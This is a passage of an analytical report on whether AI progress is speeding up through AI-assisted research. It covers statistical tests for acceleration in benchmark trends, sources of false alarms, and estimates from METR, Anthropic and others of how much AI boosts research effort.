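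Internal company figures raise the same possibility. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for Epoch AI's version. Most of this gap probably comes from the different starting dates, since the models that have set records on Epoch AI's index since August 2025 give a rate of about 16.7 points a year.

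Anthropic's models show a larger change. On Anthropic's own index, METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Reasoning models arrived during the earlier period, so this would be a second acceleration. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, and that the case for a continuing rise depends on models Anthropic hasn't released. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

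Weak self-reinforcement would be hard to notice in the public data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, so the rise since September 2024 is equivalent to using about 44 times as much compute. If we treat that as the rise in A and assume κ = 0.1 with no change in outside inputs, the slope would have increased from about 12 to about 17 points a year. The scores of the record-setting models are compatible with both that increase and a constant slope of 14 points a year. Outside inputs also grew over this period, so we couldn't infer κ even from a clearly rising slope.

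More data will help only slowly to distinguish the steady trend from faster growth. If the steady trend continues, Epoch AI's 90% range for a record model's score on 1 January 2027 is 166 to 176 points. The steeper line through the last seven models would reach about 173.5 by then, which is within that range.

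## How much a short window can show

How quickly new data can settle whether growth is accelerating depends on how sharply the growth curve bends, how long the record is and how noisy the data are. The figures in the next two subsections come from applying the growth law to assumed values, not from published studies.

### The power of a test for curvature

With outside inputs fixed and a small κ, the growth law implies approximately

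ln(A/A0) ≈ g0·t + κ·g0²·t²/2

The first term is the straight line of steady exponential growth, and the second adds curvature. An analyst can fit a quadratic, a + b·t + c·t², and test whether c is above zero. If there is feedback, c should be about κ·g0²/2.

Suppose that each model's measured level misses the true curve by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. A straight line can imitate most of the rise in t², so only the remainder helps the test. Over a window of T years, this remainder has a variance of T⁴/180. With n evenly spaced models, the standard error of c is therefore

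σ·√180/(T²·√n) ≈ 13.4·σ/(T²·√n)

Dividing the expected c by this standard error gives the signal-to-noise ratio. If companies release models at a fixed rate, n grows in proportion to T, so the ratio grows as T^2.5. Doubling the length of the record makes the test 5.7 times as sensitive, compared with only 1.4 times for doubling the number of models per year.

A one-sided 5% test rejects steady growth when the estimate is at least 1.64 standard errors above zero. The true value has to be about 2.5 standard errors above zero for the estimate to reach that threshold 80% of the time.

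We again use the technology from the earlier examples, which initially triples every year (g0 = 1.1) and has weak feedback (κ = 0.1). We assume six usable models a year and σ = 0.3, so a typical model is off by about 35%. That error is about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, which is close to the uncertainty in real scores.

| Length of record | Models | Growth rate, relative to the start | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of detection |
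|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 1.3 times | 0.2 | 8% |
| 4 years | 24 | 1.8 times | 1.2 | 32% |
| 6 years | 36 | 2.9 times | 3.2 | 95% |

With two years of data, the test is barely better than a random alarm that goes off 5% of the time. It reaches 80% power with about 5.4 years of data.

The quadratic understates the chance of detection in later years because it leaves out the higher terms that make a self-reinforcing curve bend more and more. Fitting the same quadratic to the full curve raises the ratio after four years from 1.2 to 2.0, and the test reaches 80% power after about 4.3 years, when the growth rate has almost doubled. The correction hardly matters at two years, where the chance of detection is still only 8%.

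### Shocks that last

Independent errors are a reasonable description of noise in a benchmark but a poor one of luck in research. If a laboratory happens to find a good training method a year early, all later models benefit, and the whole curve moves up from that date. Plagues cause the same problem in population histories.

Suppose instead that random shocks accumulate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 after one year and 0.3·√t after t years. Shocks of about this size would arise if progress came from about 13 ideas a year, arriving at random and each worth 8.5%. The analyst now looks for an upward slope in the growth rate. That slope should be κ·g0², or 0.12 per year.

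Split the record into short stretches of length Δ. The growth rate measured in each has an error of 0.3/√Δ, and there are T/Δ stretches, spread over the window with a variance of T²/12. The standard error of the slope is then

(0.3/√Δ)/√((T/Δ)·T²/12) = √12·0.3/T^1.5

Δ has cancelled, so the number of models doesn't matter. More frequent releases trace the technology's path in finer detail, but there is still only one path, with a fixed amount of random variation. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.3 after two years, 0.9 after four and 1.7 after six. Even after six years, the chance of detection is only about 53%. With the full curve instead of the approximation, 80% power takes just under five years.

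An ordinary regression assumes independent errors, so it can give false alarms when shocks last. With 24 models over four years, it will find a "significant" upward bend in a steadily improving technology about 30% of the time. With 96 models over the same four years, the false-alarm rate rises to about 40%, because the regression counts each extra model as independent evidence.

Real records contain both kinds of noise and other kinds of repetition. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. If repeated runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Repeated runs therefore add less information than their number suggests.

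### A nearly ideal observer

The assumed noise of 0.3 could be too high or too low, so it helps to know what an observer could achieve with no measurement error. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models progress as a series of separate ideas. Each idea raises the technology level by the same percentage, and the wait for the next one is random. The average wait is constant under steady growth, but under self-reinforcing growth it shrinks by a fixed percentage after each idea.

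The hypothetical observer has far more information than any real analyst. They see each idea the moment it arrives, and know the initial rate of ideas and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. Their only task is to decide, once, whether the rate is accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

For illustration, Li and colleagues set κ at 0.39 and the initial doubling time at about 4.5 months. The smooth growth law would then reach infinity after about 17 months. The wait depends heavily on the size of the ideas:

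| Each idea improves the technology by | Ideas needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left before the blow-up | 90% range for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% (a tenfold rise) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

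When progress comes in many small steps, luck averages out and the observer can decide with most of the time still left. When it comes in doublings, the growth rate reaches 11 times its initial value before the evidence is good enough to decide. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations of a model, not forecasts, and that we have no real-world measure of how big one "idea" is.

When steps are small, reliably detecting feedback takes about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) ideas, where ℓ is the fraction by which each idea speeds up the arrival of the next. For the weaker feedback in the worked example (κ = 0.1, initial tripling every year), that means about 320 ideas of 1% each, which would take about two and a half years to arrive. So even a perfect record of very fine-grained progress couldn't reliably reveal feedback this weak within two years.

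An observer who didn't know the initial rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough for every case, because however long the record is, some acceleration is weak enough for a 5% test to miss it almost 95% of the time.

### Abrupt changes are easier to see

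In the worked example, a sudden doubling of the growth rate would put the technology 0.275 above its old trend on the logarithmic scale after three months. Gradual feedback with κ = 0.1 would put it about 0.004 above, roughly a seventieth as much. With six models a year and independent errors, a test for the sudden change would reach 80% power after about seven months if the analyst knew the old trend and the date of the break.

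Ho and colleagues tested this case on artificial data. They generated 600 models spread over 2020 to 2030. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027, then twice as fast. They added random noise to each model's capability, with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about five weeks of progress at the initial pace. They then created 30 artificial benchmarks of rising difficulty, tested each model on a random quarter of them, and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%.

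The detector estimated the models' capabilities from their scores alone. It then fitted two straight lines to the leading models, with a break at the best-fitting date, and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. In the main example, the pace of progress doubled, and the detector flagged the change about three months later.

Of the assumptions varied, noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times its baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster if every model accelerated than if only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, as an eightfold speed-up took about as long to detect as a twofold one.

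The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Some of the quick detections may therefore have been alarms that would have occurred even without an acceleration, which could also help explain why larger accelerations weren't much easier to detect.

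Even if the detector caught every real doubling, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. An alarm would therefore raise a 20% probability that the pace had doubled to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, and they call their approach ad hoc.

The 1.95-fold speed-up they dated to April 2024 in real data falls just short of their threshold of 2 for a doubling, so strictly it doesn't count as a detection. But if the estimated ratio is as likely to be too low as too high, a threshold of 2 will miss a real doubling about half the time, so the estimate itself is more informative than whether it passed the threshold.

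### Testing for "jolts"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a different sign of acceleration, based on the third derivative of capability, which Orban calls the jolt. The first derivative is the speed of progress, the second is its acceleration, and the third shows whether that acceleration is increasing. The method smooths a data series, estimates all three derivatives, and combines several features of the result, including the height and duration of any peak.

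In simulations, the detector found 95% of true jolts at low noise, with 5% false positives. At high noise it found 85%, with 15% false positives. These rates look much better than those of Ho and colleagues, but Orban's text doesn't give the noise levels or the number of observations behind them, so we can't tell whether the detector would do as well on a series as sparse as the AI record. Orban applied it only to simulated series and says the hypothesis still needs testing on real data.

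A more basic problem is that Orban defines "superexponential" growth by a positive third derivative, or jolt, while acknowledging that this isn't sufficient for shrinking doubling times. A plain exponential has a positive jolt at every date, because all its derivatives are positive. So does t⁴, which passes through 1, 16, 81 and 256 in successive years while its growth rate falls. A positive jolt can therefore occur whether the growth rate is rising, constant or falling.

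Taking logarithms first would fix the definition, but then the second derivative is enough to show whether the growth rate is rising. Using the third derivative would lose most of the statistical power. In the worked example, with 24 models over four years, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.09 for the cubic term, compared with 1.2 for the quadratic term.

### What inflates false alarms

All the error rates above assume that the analyst chose the test before looking at the data. But people usually test for acceleration because a chart seems to bend, so any random variation that contributed to the bend also gets counted as evidence of acceleration.

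The choice of start date can change what a short window shows. Suppose growth is steady and an analyst divides four years into eight half-years. The chance that at least one of them looks unusually fast at the 5% level is about 34%. If the analyst notices that half-year, makes it the start of a "new trend" and reports an ordinary 5% test, the chance of a false positive is far higher than the stated 5%. The start date matters even without such a search. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the apparent speed-up fell from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times, and the estimated break moved to mid-2024.

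Repeated testing has a similar effect. Li and colleagues warn that their error rates apply to a single decision, not to an alarm that someone checks after every idea. The problem is worse for curvature than one might expect, because a longer record contains so much more information that the shorter record within it barely affects the result. Tests after one, two, four and eight years are therefore nearly independent, and together they have close to an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

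Most capability charts show only models that set a record on release. This keeps weak and specialised models out of the trend, but it also selects for overestimates. A model that scores too low by chance is left off the chart, while one that scores too high is included and can keep the next few models off. The errors in the charted scores are therefore neither symmetric nor independent.

Selection alone needn't bend the trend if its effect stays constant, but the effect grows with the number of competitors. Among 5 equally capable models, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, and among 20 it is 1.87. If the number of comparable models released each quarter rose from 5 to 20, the record would rise by 0.7 standard deviations without any improvement in AI. If the errors have a standard deviation of two ECI points, that is about 1.4 points, or more than a month of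 progress at the recent pace. Growth in the industry could therefore make progress appear to accelerate modestly when it hasn't.

Saturated tests can make steady progress look like a stall followed by a burst. When the best models reach the top of a test, their scores stop rising even if capability keeps improving. If a harder test then replaces it, the next model's score includes all the progress that the old test missed. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, but the old test is saturated for six months before it is replaced. The 5 points gained in those months then appear all at once. Retesting the older models on the new test would remove this artefact.

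The scale can also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, while difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line of models that improved steadily would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then seem to slow down.

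Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have risen exponentially. They found that METR's usual estimates, which assume no flat part, almost exactly match a rescaled measure of the models' underlying ability, so the published chart may be a better guide to ability than to task length. But if METR extends its suite to longer tasks, new flat or steep stretches could appear, and the usual method wouldn't detect them.

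Results from different tests can also be hard to combine. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) names three bottlenecks: too few models have results on the same measures, the links between benchmarks are uncertain, and the evidence comes from few sources. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. This could temporarily make the latest models look more capable than they are, and a false acceleration would be most convincing at that end of the data.

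Trying many curves also makes a false alarm more likely. Epoch AI ruled out negative curvature in its comparison, so the quadratic and log-augmented curves could bend only upwards. Even when growth is steady, a quadratic fitted to data with symmetric noise will bend upwards in half of all samples. Some of the first fits had only four or five data points per curve. Epoch AI judged the curves on later data, which is a good safeguard because an accidental bend usually predicts badly, but it is weaker when there are only a few later models to predict. A flexible search can just as easily find a slowdown, as the S-curve of Ge and colleagues shows.

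### Two years without a detected bend

The opposite mistake is to conclude that growth is steady because a test found no acceleration. In the worked example, a two-year test finds no acceleration 95% of the time if growth is steady and 92% of the time if it is self-reinforcing with κ = 0.1. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should be about 51% confident that growth is steady after this result.

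Stronger feedback is easier to detect. But even with κ = 0.3, which would nearly triple the growth rate within two years, a test using the same 12 models would miss the feedback slightly more than half the time.

It is more informative to report a range for κ than a pass or a fail. If growth really is steady and outside inputs are fixed, the 95% margin around an estimate of κ is:

| Length of record | Independent errors | Lasting shocks |
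|---|---|---|
| 2 years | ±0.94 | ±0.60 |
| 4 years | ±0.17 | ±0.21 |
| 6 years | ±0.06 | ±0.11 |

These margins are wide compared with the differences that matter. The estimates for Stockfish, for example, imply a κ of only about −0.08 if AI did all the research on fixed hardware. If errors are independent, distinguishing that value from zero takes more than five years of data.

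## Telling feedback apart from more inputs and one-off advances

Since 2023, the leading laboratories have hired more people, bought more chips, changed how they train models and started to use AI in their own research. A capability chart shows only the combined effect of these changes, so we would need other evidence to separate them even if we knew exactly how fast AI progress was speeding up.

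### One curve, three causes

Let X stand for the people and chips that a laboratory adds from outside, and U for the uplift from AI, which multiplies the research they do. Research effort is then X·U, and the growth law becomes

ln g = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln X + λ·ln U

Earlier sections kept θ constant. A new training method can raise it by letting researchers make improvements that they couldn't make before.

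If λ is 0.6, efficiency grows twice as fast when a laboratory has 3.2 times as many people and chips, when AI multiplies their research by 3.2, or when a new method doubles θ. All three changes bend the efficiency curve by the same amount. A laboratory can also bend the capability curve without more research, by training its models with more computing power.

The curves do eventually diverge, because uplift from AI can keep rising as the models improve, while the effect of a single expansion or a new method fades. But it takes years to see this in the curve alone. Records of timing and inputs could help sooner:

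| Cause | When growth speeds up | Where the effect is largest | When growth slows again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips or staff | After they start to grow faster | Laboratories that expanded | When the laboratory stops expanding |
| A new method | When each laboratory adopts it | Models trained with it, and tasks that suit it | When its easy gains run out |
| AI doing research | After researchers start to rely on it | Laboratories with the best internal models | When researchers lose access to it |

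The causes also reinforce one another. Reasoning models were a new method, but they also made AI more useful to researchers, and they earn revenue that pays for chips. This makes it hard to work out how much each cause contributed. Suppose that extra chips double the pace of progress and AI doubles it again, so the pace rises from 1 to 4. Removing either one would cut the pace to 2, so each seems to account for two thirds of the increase, and the shares add up to more than the whole.

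### Why feedback probably didn't cause the 2024 acceleration

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. Below, we use the growth law and published conversion rates to estimate roughly how large each cause would have had to be to add the extra 8 points a year.

Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points, that growth would have had to rise to about fifteenfold a year to supply the extra 8 points by itself. The world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A laboratory could outpace that for a while by moving chips from experiments to final training runs, which took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But little public data exists on training compute since then, so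 we can't completely rule out faster compute growth as the explanation.

More staff or AI assistance would have had to act by improving algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency was tripling every year and training compute kept growing at its old pace, the growth rate of efficiency would have had to roughly double. With λ = 0.6, that would have required research effort to jump about 3.5-fold on top of its usual growth. Headcount at the leading laboratories was growing two- to threefold a year, so they would have had to add more than a year's worth of extra growth within a few months through hiring.

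The timing makes AI assistance an even less plausible explanation. In early 2025, after the acceleration had begun, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. These programmers weren't AI researchers, and they worked on software they already knew well, which may have left less for AI to add. But it would be surprising if similar tools had multiplied research effort 3.5-fold at the laboratories the year before.

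A new method fits the timing of the acceleration much better. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML, the only index that didn't accelerate, tests models under conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But as Epoch AI points out, reasoning models combined several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning.

Part of the "new method" may therefore be a temporary surge in one input. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold in each of two years without buying more chips. After that, its reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as its total training compute. If this surge made the ECI line steeper, the line should eventually become less steep, which had not happened by September 2026. Developers could settle the question by publishing how much compute each model used at each stage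 of training.

The slow period before 2024 is also puzzling, because training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, which should have added about 10 points annually by itself, but the index rose by only 6. Perhaps the record-setting models of that period weren't much larger than their predecessors, or perhaps the conversion from compute to points is wrong. If the models had stopped growing, some of the later speed-up may have been a return to normal.

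### A verdict that depends on one growth rate

The 2024 acceleration probably began without much help from AI, but the feedback loop could have become strong enough to matter since then. In Cunningham and colleagues' test for this, three quantities must multiply to more than 1: the returns to research, how strongly effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

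They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which puts the returns to research, r, at 1. Capability rises by about 15 ECI points for every tenfold improvement in efficiency, or about 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency (natural log). Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

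The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at only about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

The first row of the next table gives their result. The other rows use the same formula but aren't from their paper.

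| Assumptions | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples yearly, fourfold uplift | 15% | 9% | No |
| Efficiency grows tenfold yearly, fourfold uplift | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Efficiency triples yearly, twofold uplift | 15% | 4% | No |
| Efficiency grows tenfold yearly, twofold uplift | 7% | 4% | No |
| Efficiency grows tenfold and effort fivefold yearly, fourfold uplift | 11% | 9% | No |

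With a fourfold uplift, the conclusion changes when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year, well inside the range Anson Ho considers plausible. The last row matters because laboratories now spend far more on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the old estimates assume, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

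We can also estimate efficiency growth from the ECI trend, but only if we know how much training compute was used. A rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to using about 8.6 times as much compute each year. If the record-setting models' actual training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grew only about 1.9-fold. If their compute stayed flat, efficiency grew the full 8.6-fold. With the fourfold uplift, Cunningham and colleagues' condition clearly fails in the first case and is narrowly met in the second. We therefore can't say firmly whether the condition is met without training compute figures, which laboratories have largely stopped publishing.

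The 9% figure is also an average, while the condition depends on how much the next point adds. Early improvements may have helped researchers very little and recent ones a lot. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and they describe people's own work, which isn't the same as research effort.

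People are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. In the earlier intermediate case, where each input's effect equals its share of spending, a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises research effort by only 59%. Spread over 16 points, that is about 3% per point, well below every threshold in the table. A twelvefold gain would raise effort 2.3-fold.

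Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't rely on self-reports. Older estimates imply that improving a model by one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the gain in effort per point. With the higher estimate, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. With the lower estimate, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a quarter to a half of the budget would be enough. No laboratory has published the share it spends this way.

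### Why 49% of simulations isn't a 49% chance

Tadepalli combined the uncertainties more systematically. In his model, an explosion happens only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which means the measure of returns he calculates for each must exceed 1.

He chose a range for each of six inputs, such as the growth of laboratory staff and how easily one research task can replace another. He then drew 200,000 random combinations from those ranges:

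| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

With his central inputs, the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws, so in his model an explosion is more likely to fail because laboratories can't run enough AI researchers than because those researchers can't learn new tasks.

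He says that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges for the draws to cover the published estimates, and different ranges would have given a different share. By a rough calculation, if we kept his spread for the efficiency returns but centred the growth of efficiency on Ho's tenfold estimate, the efficiency condition would hold in about 99% of draws instead of 56%. If we centred it on the 2.2-fold rate from Gundlach's study, the condition would hold in about 42%. More draws would reduce the sampling error in these percentages, but the percentages would still depend on the chosen ranges.

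The model also leaves out experimental chips and full automation, which could change the answer in opposite directions. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but his main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025.

The simulation is more useful for identifying which measurements matter. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

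Cunningham and colleagues' verdict also depends on efficiency growth, but they need the efficiency of training a model, while Tadepalli mainly needs the efficiency of running one, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. A laboratory that published only its training efficiency would therefore help Cunningham and colleagues' calibration more than Tadepalli's.

### What laboratories and auditors have measured

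Surveys usually find that people think AI helps them a great deal. Technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, much less than Anthropic's staff did. Such answers need checking, because programmers in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Tools have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about productivity now, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

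Counting output has different problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI can make code longer without making it more useful, and engineers may now write programs that weren't worth their time before. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is closer to what matters for the feedback loop, though choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

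Anthropic's automation index covers a wider range of work. As Tadepalli describes it, the company divided its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't check the ratings, because the company produced them with its own models and published neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores.

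A 26% share doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. If AI did that work without using any of the laboratory's resources, and research needed every task in fixed proportions, people could concentrate on the remaining 74% and the laboratory could do at most 1.35 times as much research. If tasks could partly replace one another, with the σ of 0.5 used earlier, the limit would be 1.8 times. The true gain could be smaller, because Claude still needs human supervision and uses chips that experiments also need. But these limits apply only to work that people could already do, and don't count any gain from AI doing it better.

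In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR came closer to finding one in November, when it estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI raised the pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times its old level, an increase of around 60%. So METR's central figures don't contradict Anthropic's finding, although both figures are uncertain enough to allow a doubling.

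According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that training compute hadn't started to grow faster, so it ruled out that rival explanation. But Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger part than AI in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so AI may have sustained or increased a speed-up that something else started. METR has to estimate what would have happened to those other factors, and their effects may have faded or grown by October 2026.

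The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. It may fall because Anthropic was catching up with competitors, perhaps by adopting methods they already used, or because other companies' unreleased models aren't in the data.

Before METR's estimate of 1.9 times, Anthropic's documents for two recent models gave speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times, according to thezvi. The three figures largely describe the same models, and the latest includes unreleased ones, so they aren't independent evidence of a rising trend.

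We can check whether METR's attribution fits the reported productivity gains. Suppose that efficiency supplied about 40% of Anthropic's earlier progress and training compute the rest. To account for 80% of the acceleration, AI would have had to make efficiency grow about 2.8 times as fast, which requires more than five times the research effort if λ is 0.6. A twelvefold gain in staff productivity multiplies research effort by only 2.3. The figures fit better if λ is close to 1, if AI also makes experiments more productive, or if nearly all of Anthropic's progress already came from efficiency, in which case about 2.5 times the effort would be enough. These numbers are rough, but they show that even a very large gain in staff productivity needn't explain most of the acceleration.

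METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic says it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR already thinks the company has crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

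A METR experiment on a narrower problem found a weaker feedback loop. Cunningham and some of his colleagues gave AI agents a budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Project contributors estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

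This fits the idea that agents quickly use up the improvements within their reach. But the agents' curve comes from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on intensively. Agents might do better in areas where laboratories have made less effort, or with a newer model. Repeating the experiment with each new model would be more informative, because it would show whether newer agents get further before progress stalls.

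### Amodei's claim and Naam's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, "is starting to happen across the industry". Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI helps to improve itself but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress without an explosion, but admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

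These positions are partly compatible. AI could double the pace of research once without raising it further. In that case, Amodei would be right that AI had sped up progress, and Naam would be right that the acceleration couldn't continue without more chips and people. They would still disagree about whether the next model would raise research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

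Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues', whose figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. If Naam means the same product of responses, his range implies that each ECI point adds about 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which multiplies research effort by roughly 1.3 to 1.6 over 16 points. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether AI has increased research effort by about half or by several times.

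Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's reasons, one of which is that AI automates only short parts of the research process in OpenAI's data. But the agents' success rate on OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so these results are better evidence that people are still needed than that AI's contribution has stopped growing. An agent that completes about half of such tasks can also save researchers a lot of time if they can quickly tell which ones it completed.

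Naam also expects diminishing returns, with each gain in capability speeding up research by less than the previous one, and continued acceleration requiring exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support him with data on research spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is what we would expect if β is above zero, but it doesn't settle whether AI can supply research effort faster than the effort needed for further progress grows.

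Naam's remaining argument, that progress hadn't visibly accelerated, is weaker now than it was in September because METR has since reported on internal models that he couldn't have included. METR's estimate doesn't disprove his argument, since it still depends on Anthropic's own index and on tasks that are easy to check.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a different reply to Naam, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, a system can make progress by persistently trying known ideas. But mathematicians can often check a proof without expensive equipment, while AI researchers may need a large training run to find out whether an idea works, so the comparison is most convincing for improvements that laboratories can test cheaply.

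The price of computing power might provide some independent evidence. In May 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this price should rise if algorithms improve quickly compared with the supply of chips, because each chip can then do more valuable work. He thought prices might be rising, but AI probably hadn't made researchers productive enough to accelerate progress by much. Prices also rise when customers want more AI services, so a rise alone wouldn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

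### Experiments and data that would separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that economists had learned most of what they could from historical data and would learn more from controlled experiments. For example, they proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train the same algorithm on old and new data, then train old and new algorithms on the same data. If most gains came from data, they would consider an explosion less likely, because a laboratory can't necessarily obtain better data just by running more AI researchers.

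They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would help show how well thinking can replace experiments. Laboratories normally give more chips to the projects they expect to succeed, so without random assignment an analyst could mistake a manager's good judgement for the effect of computing power.

Another proposal is to test algorithms found in small training runs at larger scales. This would show whether AI researchers could test most of their ideas with little computing power. Ho and Whitfill admit that the most relevant version of this experiment would require as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

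Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for data that would fill particular gaps in their formula:

| Data or experiment | Unknown it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training | Whether gains would continue with a fixed stock of chips |
| Staff numbers, split by seniority and by role | How fast human research effort is growing |
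| Spending on experiments, by area and over time | Whether experiments limit automated research |
| Spending on AI systems that do research | How much of the total effort AI supplies |
| Productivity of researchers randomly given better or worse models | How much one more ECI point raises effort |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | How much AI can discover without people |

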